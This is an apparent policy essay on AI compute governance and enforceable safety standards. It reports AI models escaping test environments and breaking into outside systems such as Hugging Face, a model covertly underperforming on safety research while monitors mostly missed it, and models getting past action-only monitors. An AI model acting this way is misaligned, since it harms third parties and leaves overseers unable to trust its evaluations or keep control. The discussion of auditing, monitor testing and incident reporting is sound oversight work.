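In the United States, the strongest legal objections concern what a mechanism collects and what it forces companies to build. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but courts give little protection to records that a customer shares with a business in the ordinary course of trade. Lu (2025) concludes in *Compute Monitoring* that a cloud customer's chip-hours and payment details are probably such records. Encrypted training data and code probably aren't, because the customer has taken steps to keep them private.

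The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and courts have treated some required disclosures as speech. They are more willing to uphold a requirement if the information is factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. A requirement to report how much compute a training run used would probably be upheld, but a requirement to judge whether a model could help criminals might not be, because that judgment is an opinion. Lu also argues that forcing providers to write software that decrypts customers' data would be compelled speech.

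Courts have not settled this last point. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple help it get into a terrorism suspect's iPhone, and Apple refused. According to Bernabei and colleagues, the FBI hired someone else to break into the phone before the court could hear the case.

These arguments favour a simple meter over a more intrusive design. A chip that reports only its total operations reveals little more than a cloud bill, whereas one that copies weights or data for the government would be more open to legal challenge. Bernabei and colleagues recommend collecting only a narrow set of facts, such as whether a run has crossed a threshold, although they would also allow snapshots of the weights. An off-switch also raises a question of due process, because a government usually has to give a company notice and a chance to respond when it takes away permission to operate. If licences lasted only a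 few days, a company could lose the use of its chips before any hearing, so the law would need to provide either a very fast appeal or temporary renewals during the case.

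## Estimating how long control of compute will work

Controlling compute lets officials monitor the developers who reach a new capability first. It also lets them keep that capability from others, but only while reproducing it takes a lot of chips. This is getting harder because developers need less compute for the same result, can train across distant sites, and use more compute after pre-training, and because China is making its own chips. Officials will probably be able to monitor the leading developers for longer than they can keep older capabilities from spreading.

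### Less compute for the same result

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The term usually includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms. Researchers measure it in two main ways. They can pick a test score, find the models that reached it with the least compute at different dates, and fit a line through them. Or they can fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and date across many AI models.

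In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used data on hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls tenfold in 8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months. The table applies this rate to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, using chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

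| Time from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | About 8,000 |
| 27 months | 10²⁵ | About 800 |
| 5½ years | 3.3 × 10²³ | About 26 |

After five and a half years, achieving the same capability takes about one three-hundredth of the original compute. On-chip controls would take at least that long to come into wide use, according to an estimate Ansari cites. No regulator could realistically monitor every group of 26 chips.

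Newer estimates range from much slower to much faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to catch up with an earlier model fell 16- to 60-fold a year, based on models from 2023 to 2025 and including post-training. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff favour strict limits on training. A reader who replied to the LessWrong version thought 60-fold was too high but threefold too low, because the older estimate leaves out distillation and post-training.

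Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has also raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), he guesses that the rate is about tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured a much lower rate, 1.57-fold a year, in experiments on small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated 2.1-fold by reconstructing the gains from individual inventions.

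| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023, partly extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 37 months |
| MIRI | Pre-training and post-training, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 12 months |
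| Patel and Han | Pre-training of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 61 months |

All of these figures are unreliable. Trend lines fitted to test scores often depend on only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the compute. Extending that single comparison over a year would give a 240-million-fold improvement in compute efficiency. The statistical models have a different weakness, because they assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Ho reports a criticism that correcting this could make his 2024 growth rate up to nine times slower.

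The estimates that include post-training and distillation are the most relevant to regulators, since someone who wants a capability will use whatever method works. But those estimates depend on benchmarks, and developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally useful elsewhere. Regulators can reasonably plan on the assumption that the compute needed to reach a given capability will fall tenfold every one to three years.

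### Whether efficiency depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested where the gains came from by training small models with and without various inventions of the past decade. Together, these inventions cut the compute needed by less than tenfold. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM at several sizes. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

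Extrapolating to the much larger runs of 2023, they attribute 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If that is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from many new ideas came from using a few ideas with more compute.

This would help compute governance, because developers limited to small runs would gain less from new methods, and a cap on compute would slow the discovery of more. A review summarised in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly found that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and validate the largest past advances. But under a cap, developers would keep the methods they already know.

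The evidence is also thin. It is an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. Ho points out that capabilities improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which scale alone can't explain.

Better data may explain part of it. Patel and Han combined model designs and public datasets from different years and trained small models on each combination. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, using datasets from 2025 instead of 2019 reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while using the newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Chip controls do little to stop someone from downloading a better dataset. However, Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that people can improve a fixed stock of web text only so far.

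The price of using a model can fall without any drop in the compute needed to train it, because the company has newer chips, a smaller model or more competition. Training compute can even rise as prices fall. Patel and Han note that developers train some frontier models on up to 100 times more data, relative to their size, than would make the best use of training compute. This takes more compute in training but produces a smaller model that is cheaper to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes one estimate based on prices, but the estimate's figure of about threefold a year excludes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

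### Why the largest developers stay ahead

Efficiency also helps the developers with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone gets more from the same budget, so the largest developers tend to reach new capabilities first.

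Spending has widened the gap further. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Few newcomers could match that spending, however efficient their methods.

The argument is a convincing reason to watch the largest developers, but it is less reassuring about capabilities that are dangerous in themselves. A small group that can train a model to help design a pathogen remains dangerous even if a large company has a better model. The company's model might help with defence, but Pilz and colleagues accept that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be much easier. They also expect the leaders' advantage to shrink where performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits.

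The leaders' advantage is also becoming harder to see in individual training runs. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were each trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, even though Anthropic's total spending rose steeply. To predict who will reach the next capability, a regulator should therefore look at a developer's whole stock of compute, including what it uses for experiments.

### Training over distant sites

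Chips that train a model together normally exchange results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, for a model with 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take about eight days over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. The whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

Researchers have found ways to train a model across several sites with far less communication between them. In a method called DiLoCo, each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it independently for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments. The sites then average their changes and continue from the result. They can also compress what they send by transmitting only the largest changes, rounding them heavily and saving the rest for a later exchange.

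The copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing about a third of the compute. If the trend held, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to reach the same performance.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest run of this kind with published results. Participants around the world, each using at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. They cut the traffic by a factor of more than 4,000 by exchanging updates only every 30 steps and compressing them 146-fold. Their machines spent 94.5% of the time computing.

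By the usual formula, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the European threshold and a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. The model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. In this case, training over the internet was more than two and a half years behind training in an ordinary data centre.

In *Orion-100B*, a report from another developer of such systems, Cruz estimates that one Covenant participant's chips cost about $50 an hour. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, and at the published pace the run would have taken about 80 days. The chips would therefore have cost roughly $1.6 million, or $2.4 million including participants whose work the system rejected.

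Cruz's own system divides a single copy of the model between participants, so each needs only one chip, which costs about $1.25 an hour. It trained a model with 100 billion parameters about 65% as fast as the same chips would have in one building. The developers stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The run showed that the technique works at this size, but it used only about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, too little to produce a useful model.

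Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest internet-based training runs has grown 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen in the 2020s, because these networks would have to attract an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak, which is far below the frontier but twice the European threshold. Another year of 20-fold growth from Covenant-72B would bring an internet-based run close to that threshold by spring 2027.

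A regulator's options for controlling distributed training depend on who is doing it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that train over the internet with no central point of control. Linked data centres are not much harder to govern than a single one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, each of which would still be among the largest in the world. Officials could therefore find all the sites, though they would need to count their compute together.

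A community run may have no operator to receive an order, but in practice these runs still depend on ordinary companies. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company, and a court could order Cloudflare to stop providing that storage.

The hardest case is a well-funded developer that deliberately hides. Rahman (2026) simulated this case in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and concluded that such a developer could exceed today's thresholds with scattered hardware, though at a higher cost than in one data centre. He recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, examining companies' accounts, and requiring owners to register clusters based on memory as well as speed. These measures make sense because the developer still has to buy chips and employ people to run them. Distributed training therefore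 weakens rules that depend on spotting large buildings and makes a chip registry more important.

### Compute used after pre-training

GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On some benchmarks, the first reasoning models improved as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

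A training threshold doesn't cover what users do with a model later. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 1,000 tokens before answering a question. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Writing 100,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and may let the model solve much harder problems. Its training compute is the same in both cases, so a model below the threshold could become dangerous without further training.

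Extra inference usually improves performance with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each equal improvement takes several times as much computing as the last. Using it at scale also requires many chips. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need 50 seconds to produce the longer answer, so producing a million such answers in a day would require almost 600 chips. Real services would need more, since inference often uses chips less efficiently than training.

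Control of chips therefore still covers large-scale inference, even where a training threshold does not. A cloud provider can cut off customers whatever job they are running, and a chip licence limits every kind of computing. Neither would stop someone from using a small number of chips to ask a model a few hard questions, and a few answers are enough for some kinds of misuse.

Regulators may also need to measure chips differently. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Improvements in memory and in the connections between chips account for the difference. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 measures chips by their arithmetic alone, so its limit allows more inference as memory and connections improve.

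Reinforcement learning also makes distributed training easier. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts from which a model learns. This requires little communication, and the machines doing it can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 groups of machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters in a run called INTELLECT-2. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. An inspector who saw only the machines generating attempts might reasonably conclude that they were running a chatbot, not helping to train a model.

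### Chips made in China

Export controls and on-chip mechanisms both depend on a few companies in the United States and allied countries making nearly all advanced AI chips. Ansari warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this concentration may not last much longer than the years needed to develop and deploy the mechanisms.

China's own chips are still well behind in quantity. Huawei's Ascend-based site at Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. If the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, it was at Horinger's level around August 2024. Production elsewhere is also growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, the American company Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with computing power equal to 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

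Even so, 7% of the largest site's capacity is a lot of computing power. In December 2025, the largest data centres each held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If Colossus 2 has at least that many, Horinger has the equivalent of at least 21,000. At the sustained speed used above, Horinger could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about four and a half months, if its Ascend chips work together as efficiently as Nvidia's.

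One site is a poor guide to national output, and much less is publicly known about how many AI chips Chinese factories make, or how reliable those chips are, than about TSMC's customers. But Horinger suggests that export controls can no longer prevent China from training a model above California's threshold. The controls can still limit how many such models it trains, how many experiments it runs first and how widely it deploys the results. Other countries would need China's agreement to limit individual training runs there.

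### Open weights and distillation

Someone who can download a model's weights doesn't need to train it. The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models of similar ability therefore measures how fast capabilities spread more directly than any estimate of algorithmic progress does.

In the best-known case, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, within months of o1's release and with less training compute. DeepSeek then published its model's weights. Ho thinks fast algorithmic progress partly explains DeepSeek's result, especially if the company also used a lot of distillation. One case can't establish a typical lag, and similar benchmark scores may overstate how close two models are in practice.

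DistilBERT, an early example of distillation from 2019, kept 97% of the original model's performance and took 3% of the compute used to train it. But a distilled model learns from what an existing model can already do, so distillation mainly helps followers catch up. A leading developer can slow this by limiting how many answers a customer may collect, but can't stop it entirely while selling access to the public.

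If an open model matches a dangerous capability within months, anyone with a few dozen chips could run that model, and the one to three years suggested by estimates of training efficiency no longer matter. Decisions about releasing weights may therefore affect how long a capability stays scarce more than any of the four trends. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments require the largest developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, so that others can prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Where no good defence exists, they recommend that governments find ways to restrict the spread in advance.

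## Writing standards that can be enforced

Suppose a law requires developers to test their models for dangerous biological capabilities before release. A developer could ask its model ten questions about viruses, record that the model refused to answer, and truthfully report that it had tested the model. The regulator would have no grounds to object, because the law doesn't specify what counts as a test, which result is acceptable, or who decides.

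### The parts of a standard

An enforceable standard needs seven parts. The table shows what each part must specify and how a regulator might write it for the biological case. The example is not the text of any law.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models the rule covers, and from when | Every model above the compute threshold, before anyone outside its development team uses it |
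| Requirement | What the developer must achieve | The model must not make beginners much better at listed kinds of laboratory work, unless approved safeguards are in place |
| Test method | How the assessor finds out | Harmless stand-in tasks, kept secret from the developer, on a version of the model that doesn't refuse |
| Pass criterion | Which result is good enough | With 95% confidence, the model less than doubles a beginner's success rate |
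| Records | What evidence the developer keeps | A hash of the tested weights, and every prompt, output and abandoned run |
| Assessor | Who judges the result | A laboratory that the regulator chooses and the developer can't dismiss |
| Consequence | What follows a failure or a breach | No release until the model or its safeguards pass, and a fine for releasing without a pass |

Several of these details close loopholes. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can sometimes get round the refusals, so the assessor needs a version that answers them. The hash lets an inspector confirm that the company released the weights the assessor tested. The record of abandoned runs stops a company from repeating a test until it gets the result it wants. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, five independent attempts give it a 41% chance of passing at least once.

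### Choosing the pass criterion

The pass criterion is the hardest part to write. Frontier models already outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but those tests don't show whether a beginner could use a model's answers in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) examined this in a randomised trial of 153 novices, in which one group had help from AI models and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, and independent judges assessed the results.

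In the group with AI, 5.2% of participants completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. These models would have passed under a rule that only required "no significant effect".

Passing a model whenever a trial finds no significant effect would be a poor rule, because small trials are easier to pass and developers who wanted to pass would have a reason to recruit as few people as possible. Suppose 6.6% of beginners succeed without AI, and a model doubles this rate. A trial with about 77 people in each group would have only about a one in four chance of finding a significant effect. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 320 people in each group.

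The example in the table instead requires the developer to show that any effect is small. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of individual tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is above the limit of 2, so on this measure the models would fail. The same trial can therefore produce a pass or a fail, depending on who has to prove what. More data would narrow the range, but choosing a limit of 1.5, 2 or 5 would still require a judgment about how much risk the public should bear.

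Laboratory trials are also slow. This one used models from mid-2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026. A company can't run a months-long trial before every release. Regulators could use quick written tests for each model and occasional trials to check whether those tests predict what people can do in practice.

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 show how much judgement remains even at a company with a detailed policy. Anthropic uses a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for help with novel kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos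 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

No one can safely test whether a model helps people build a novel weapon, so assessors have to infer the answer from less dangerous tasks. Anthropic's conclusions may well be right, but the company wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and decided what the results meant, so an outsider who disagreed would have no fixed criterion to appeal to.

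### What current laws require

The European Union and three US states have passed laws that cover some of the seven parts.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois' SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Main requirement | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
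| Who sets the pass criterion | Mostly the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who assesses | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The developer | The developer | The developer and an independent auditor |
| Who enforces | The Commission's AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

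The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for models with systemic risk, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the Act gives no details about how to comply. Those details are in the Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily and use to show that they meet their legal duties. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

The Code requires signatories to bring in outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception is understandable while there are few evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help train more. The Code also lets each company define what level of risk is acceptable, so it sets a test procedure but no common standard for passing.

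The Code is much more precise about reporting incidents. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A regulator can easily check whether a company met these deadlines, provided both agree on when the company learned of the incident and how serious it was.

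California took a different approach with SB 53, which Brookings describes as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability. A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own promises. A vague framework is therefore safer for the company than a precise one. The attorney general can easily check a promise to withhold a model that scores above 20% on a particular test, but not a promise to "take appropriate measures".

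SB 53 is also weak on checking compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) lists the lack of a mandatory independent audit and a dedicated regulator among the law's main gaps.

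The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends the law as a way to gather evidence. It argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules written too early could lock in bad policies, and that companies hold much of the expertise needed to write better rules. This is a good reason to start with disclosure, since nobody yet knows the right pass criterion for many risks. But it doesn't justify requiring only disclosure, and the report itself says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

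New York's law follows California's closely. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers could begin registering less than two months before the law's scheduled start date of 1 January 2027, and that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the state acts on the reports.

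In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Legislators had removed similar requirements from the New York and California bills. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that Illinois developers must give auditors everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass, because the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework.

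A company with $50 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe and at most $1 million for a first violation in New York. The state fines may matter because of the bad publicity, but on their own they would not make a company delay a valuable model.

### The first cases

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested the reach of these laws. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during testing.

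Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. New York's law might produce the same result, since its definition covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Requiring an injury before an incident must be reported is a serious weakness, because an agent that breaks out of a test without harming anyone still shows that the developer's containment failed, and a regulator would want to know that before the next escape. A better trigger would be any unauthorised access to an outside system, whatever the damage.

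The EU has gone further. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August and can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to them. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said it could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

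OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company over the incidents.

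The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act applies to testing. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the exemption covers testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest penalties don't apply during testing, when a developer knows least about what its model can do.

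Even if the Commission wins that argument, it will have to show that the companies' risk assessments were inadequate, and it has no fixed criterion for an adequate one. It also has few people for the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should make it less dependent on companies' announcements.

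### What standards bodies have written

Laws on other products often leave the technical details to standards bodies. For AI, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. Outside certifiers can check whether a company meets it, so the standard has most of the seven parts. But it covers the company's management process, not the danger of any particular model, so a company could meet the standard and still release a model that helps people make weapons.

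CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing standards to support the AI Act. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. So far, the two organisations have worked mainly on standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than frontier models. The EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027 and the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

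The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It helps a company decide which questions to ask, but doesn't set a level of risk at which the company must stop.

None of these documents gives an assessor a figure to compare with a biological test result. This gap also affects the state laws. SB 53 asks developers to explain how they use national and international standards, and Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Those requirements will mean little for frontier models until someone writes the standards.

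### Why voluntary commitments fall short

Companies have written most of the existing criteria themselves. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to set thresholds for severe risks and explain how they would stay below them. The results were uneven. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, and a tracker of the Seoul commitments that gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse.

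Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which were among its most important promises. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

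Critics saw the change as evidence that the company had put competition first. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the organisers cited the withdrawn commitments and that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development.

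Anthropic's argument about competition is plausible, since a pause by one company would not stop the others. But the same competition is why a voluntary commitment can't replace a rule. The company could withdraw its promise when keeping it became a disadvantage, and no authority could stop it. A binding rule for all leading developers would remove much of the competitive pressure, at least among companies within the regulator's reach. Requiring companies to follow their published frameworks doesn't achieve this, because SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

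### When a good score is weak evidence

A standard with all seven parts can still fail if the test doesn't measure what it is supposed to. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Recent findings give reasons to doubt the first two.

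In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research and about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

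OpenAI did not find this behaviour in a test of dangerous capabilities, but it would undermine a simple pass criterion in one. Suppose a model passes if it completes fewer than 12% of a set of dangerous tasks. A model capable of completing 16% would fail if it tried its best, but pass if it underperformed as much as GPT-6 Astra did. A low score would therefore not show that the model couldn't complete more of them.

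Assessors can reduce this problem by presenting the same task in several ways and using the highest score. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks to bring out abilities it has not shown. If the scores still differ a lot for no clear reason, the result should count as inconclusive. An inconclusive result should not permit release, because the developer would then benefit from a test that didn't work.

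Many developers look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated test environments, the models more often got past a monitor that had access only to their actions. The institute concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

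A criterion such as "the monitor found no sign of deception" will therefore become less informative as models improve. A better criterion would also test the monitor. An assessor could plant 100 examples of known misbehaviour and require the monitor to catch them all. A monitor that missed 3% of such examples would have less than a 5% chance of passing. The result would still depend on whether the planted examples resembled what a real model would do, so the assessor would have to update them regularly.

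Tests before deployment can also miss problems that appear only after long use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. A pass should therefore expire after a fixed period, and sooner if an incident reveals a failure that the test didn't cover. The case also supports applying the rule from internal use onward, since the problems appeared before any public release.

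### Who should assess the models

The remaining choice is who should run the tests and judge the results. Developers, outside auditors and governments differ in what they can see, how independent they are and what they cost.

| | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Full access to the model, data and staff | None | Lowest, since the developer already has the staff and equipment |
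| Third-party audit | Depends on the contract or the law | Limited if the developer chooses and pays the auditor | Higher, and usually paid by the developer |
| Government testing | By agreement in the UK and US, by legal power in the EU | No financial tie to the developer, but open to political pressure | High for the public, with few qualified staff |

Self-assessment will always be part of the system because nobody else can test a model every day as it develops. But a developer that finds a problem the week before a release has a strong reason to interpret the result generously. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead work on the EU's Code of Practice, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

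*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using secure access to unpublished company information. It sets out four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. The levels are useful because "audited" could otherwise describe either a week spent reading documents or a year of unrestricted testing. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, but they also know better than most what access the work requires.

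Access alone doesn't make an auditor independent. If a developer can choose its auditor, it will tend to hire the most lenient one, and an auditor that gives a client a failing result may not get another contract. A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and collect the fees itself. It could also require auditors to send their full reports to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hide a bad result.

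Government testers don't rely on AI companies for business, but in the United States and Britain they still depend on the companies' cooperation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary framework for pre-release access, after the White House had considered a mandatory review. A company that can withdraw its model from testing has some power over how the testers behave. The EU has a legal right to evaluate models, which avoids this problem if its AI Office has enough staff to use it.

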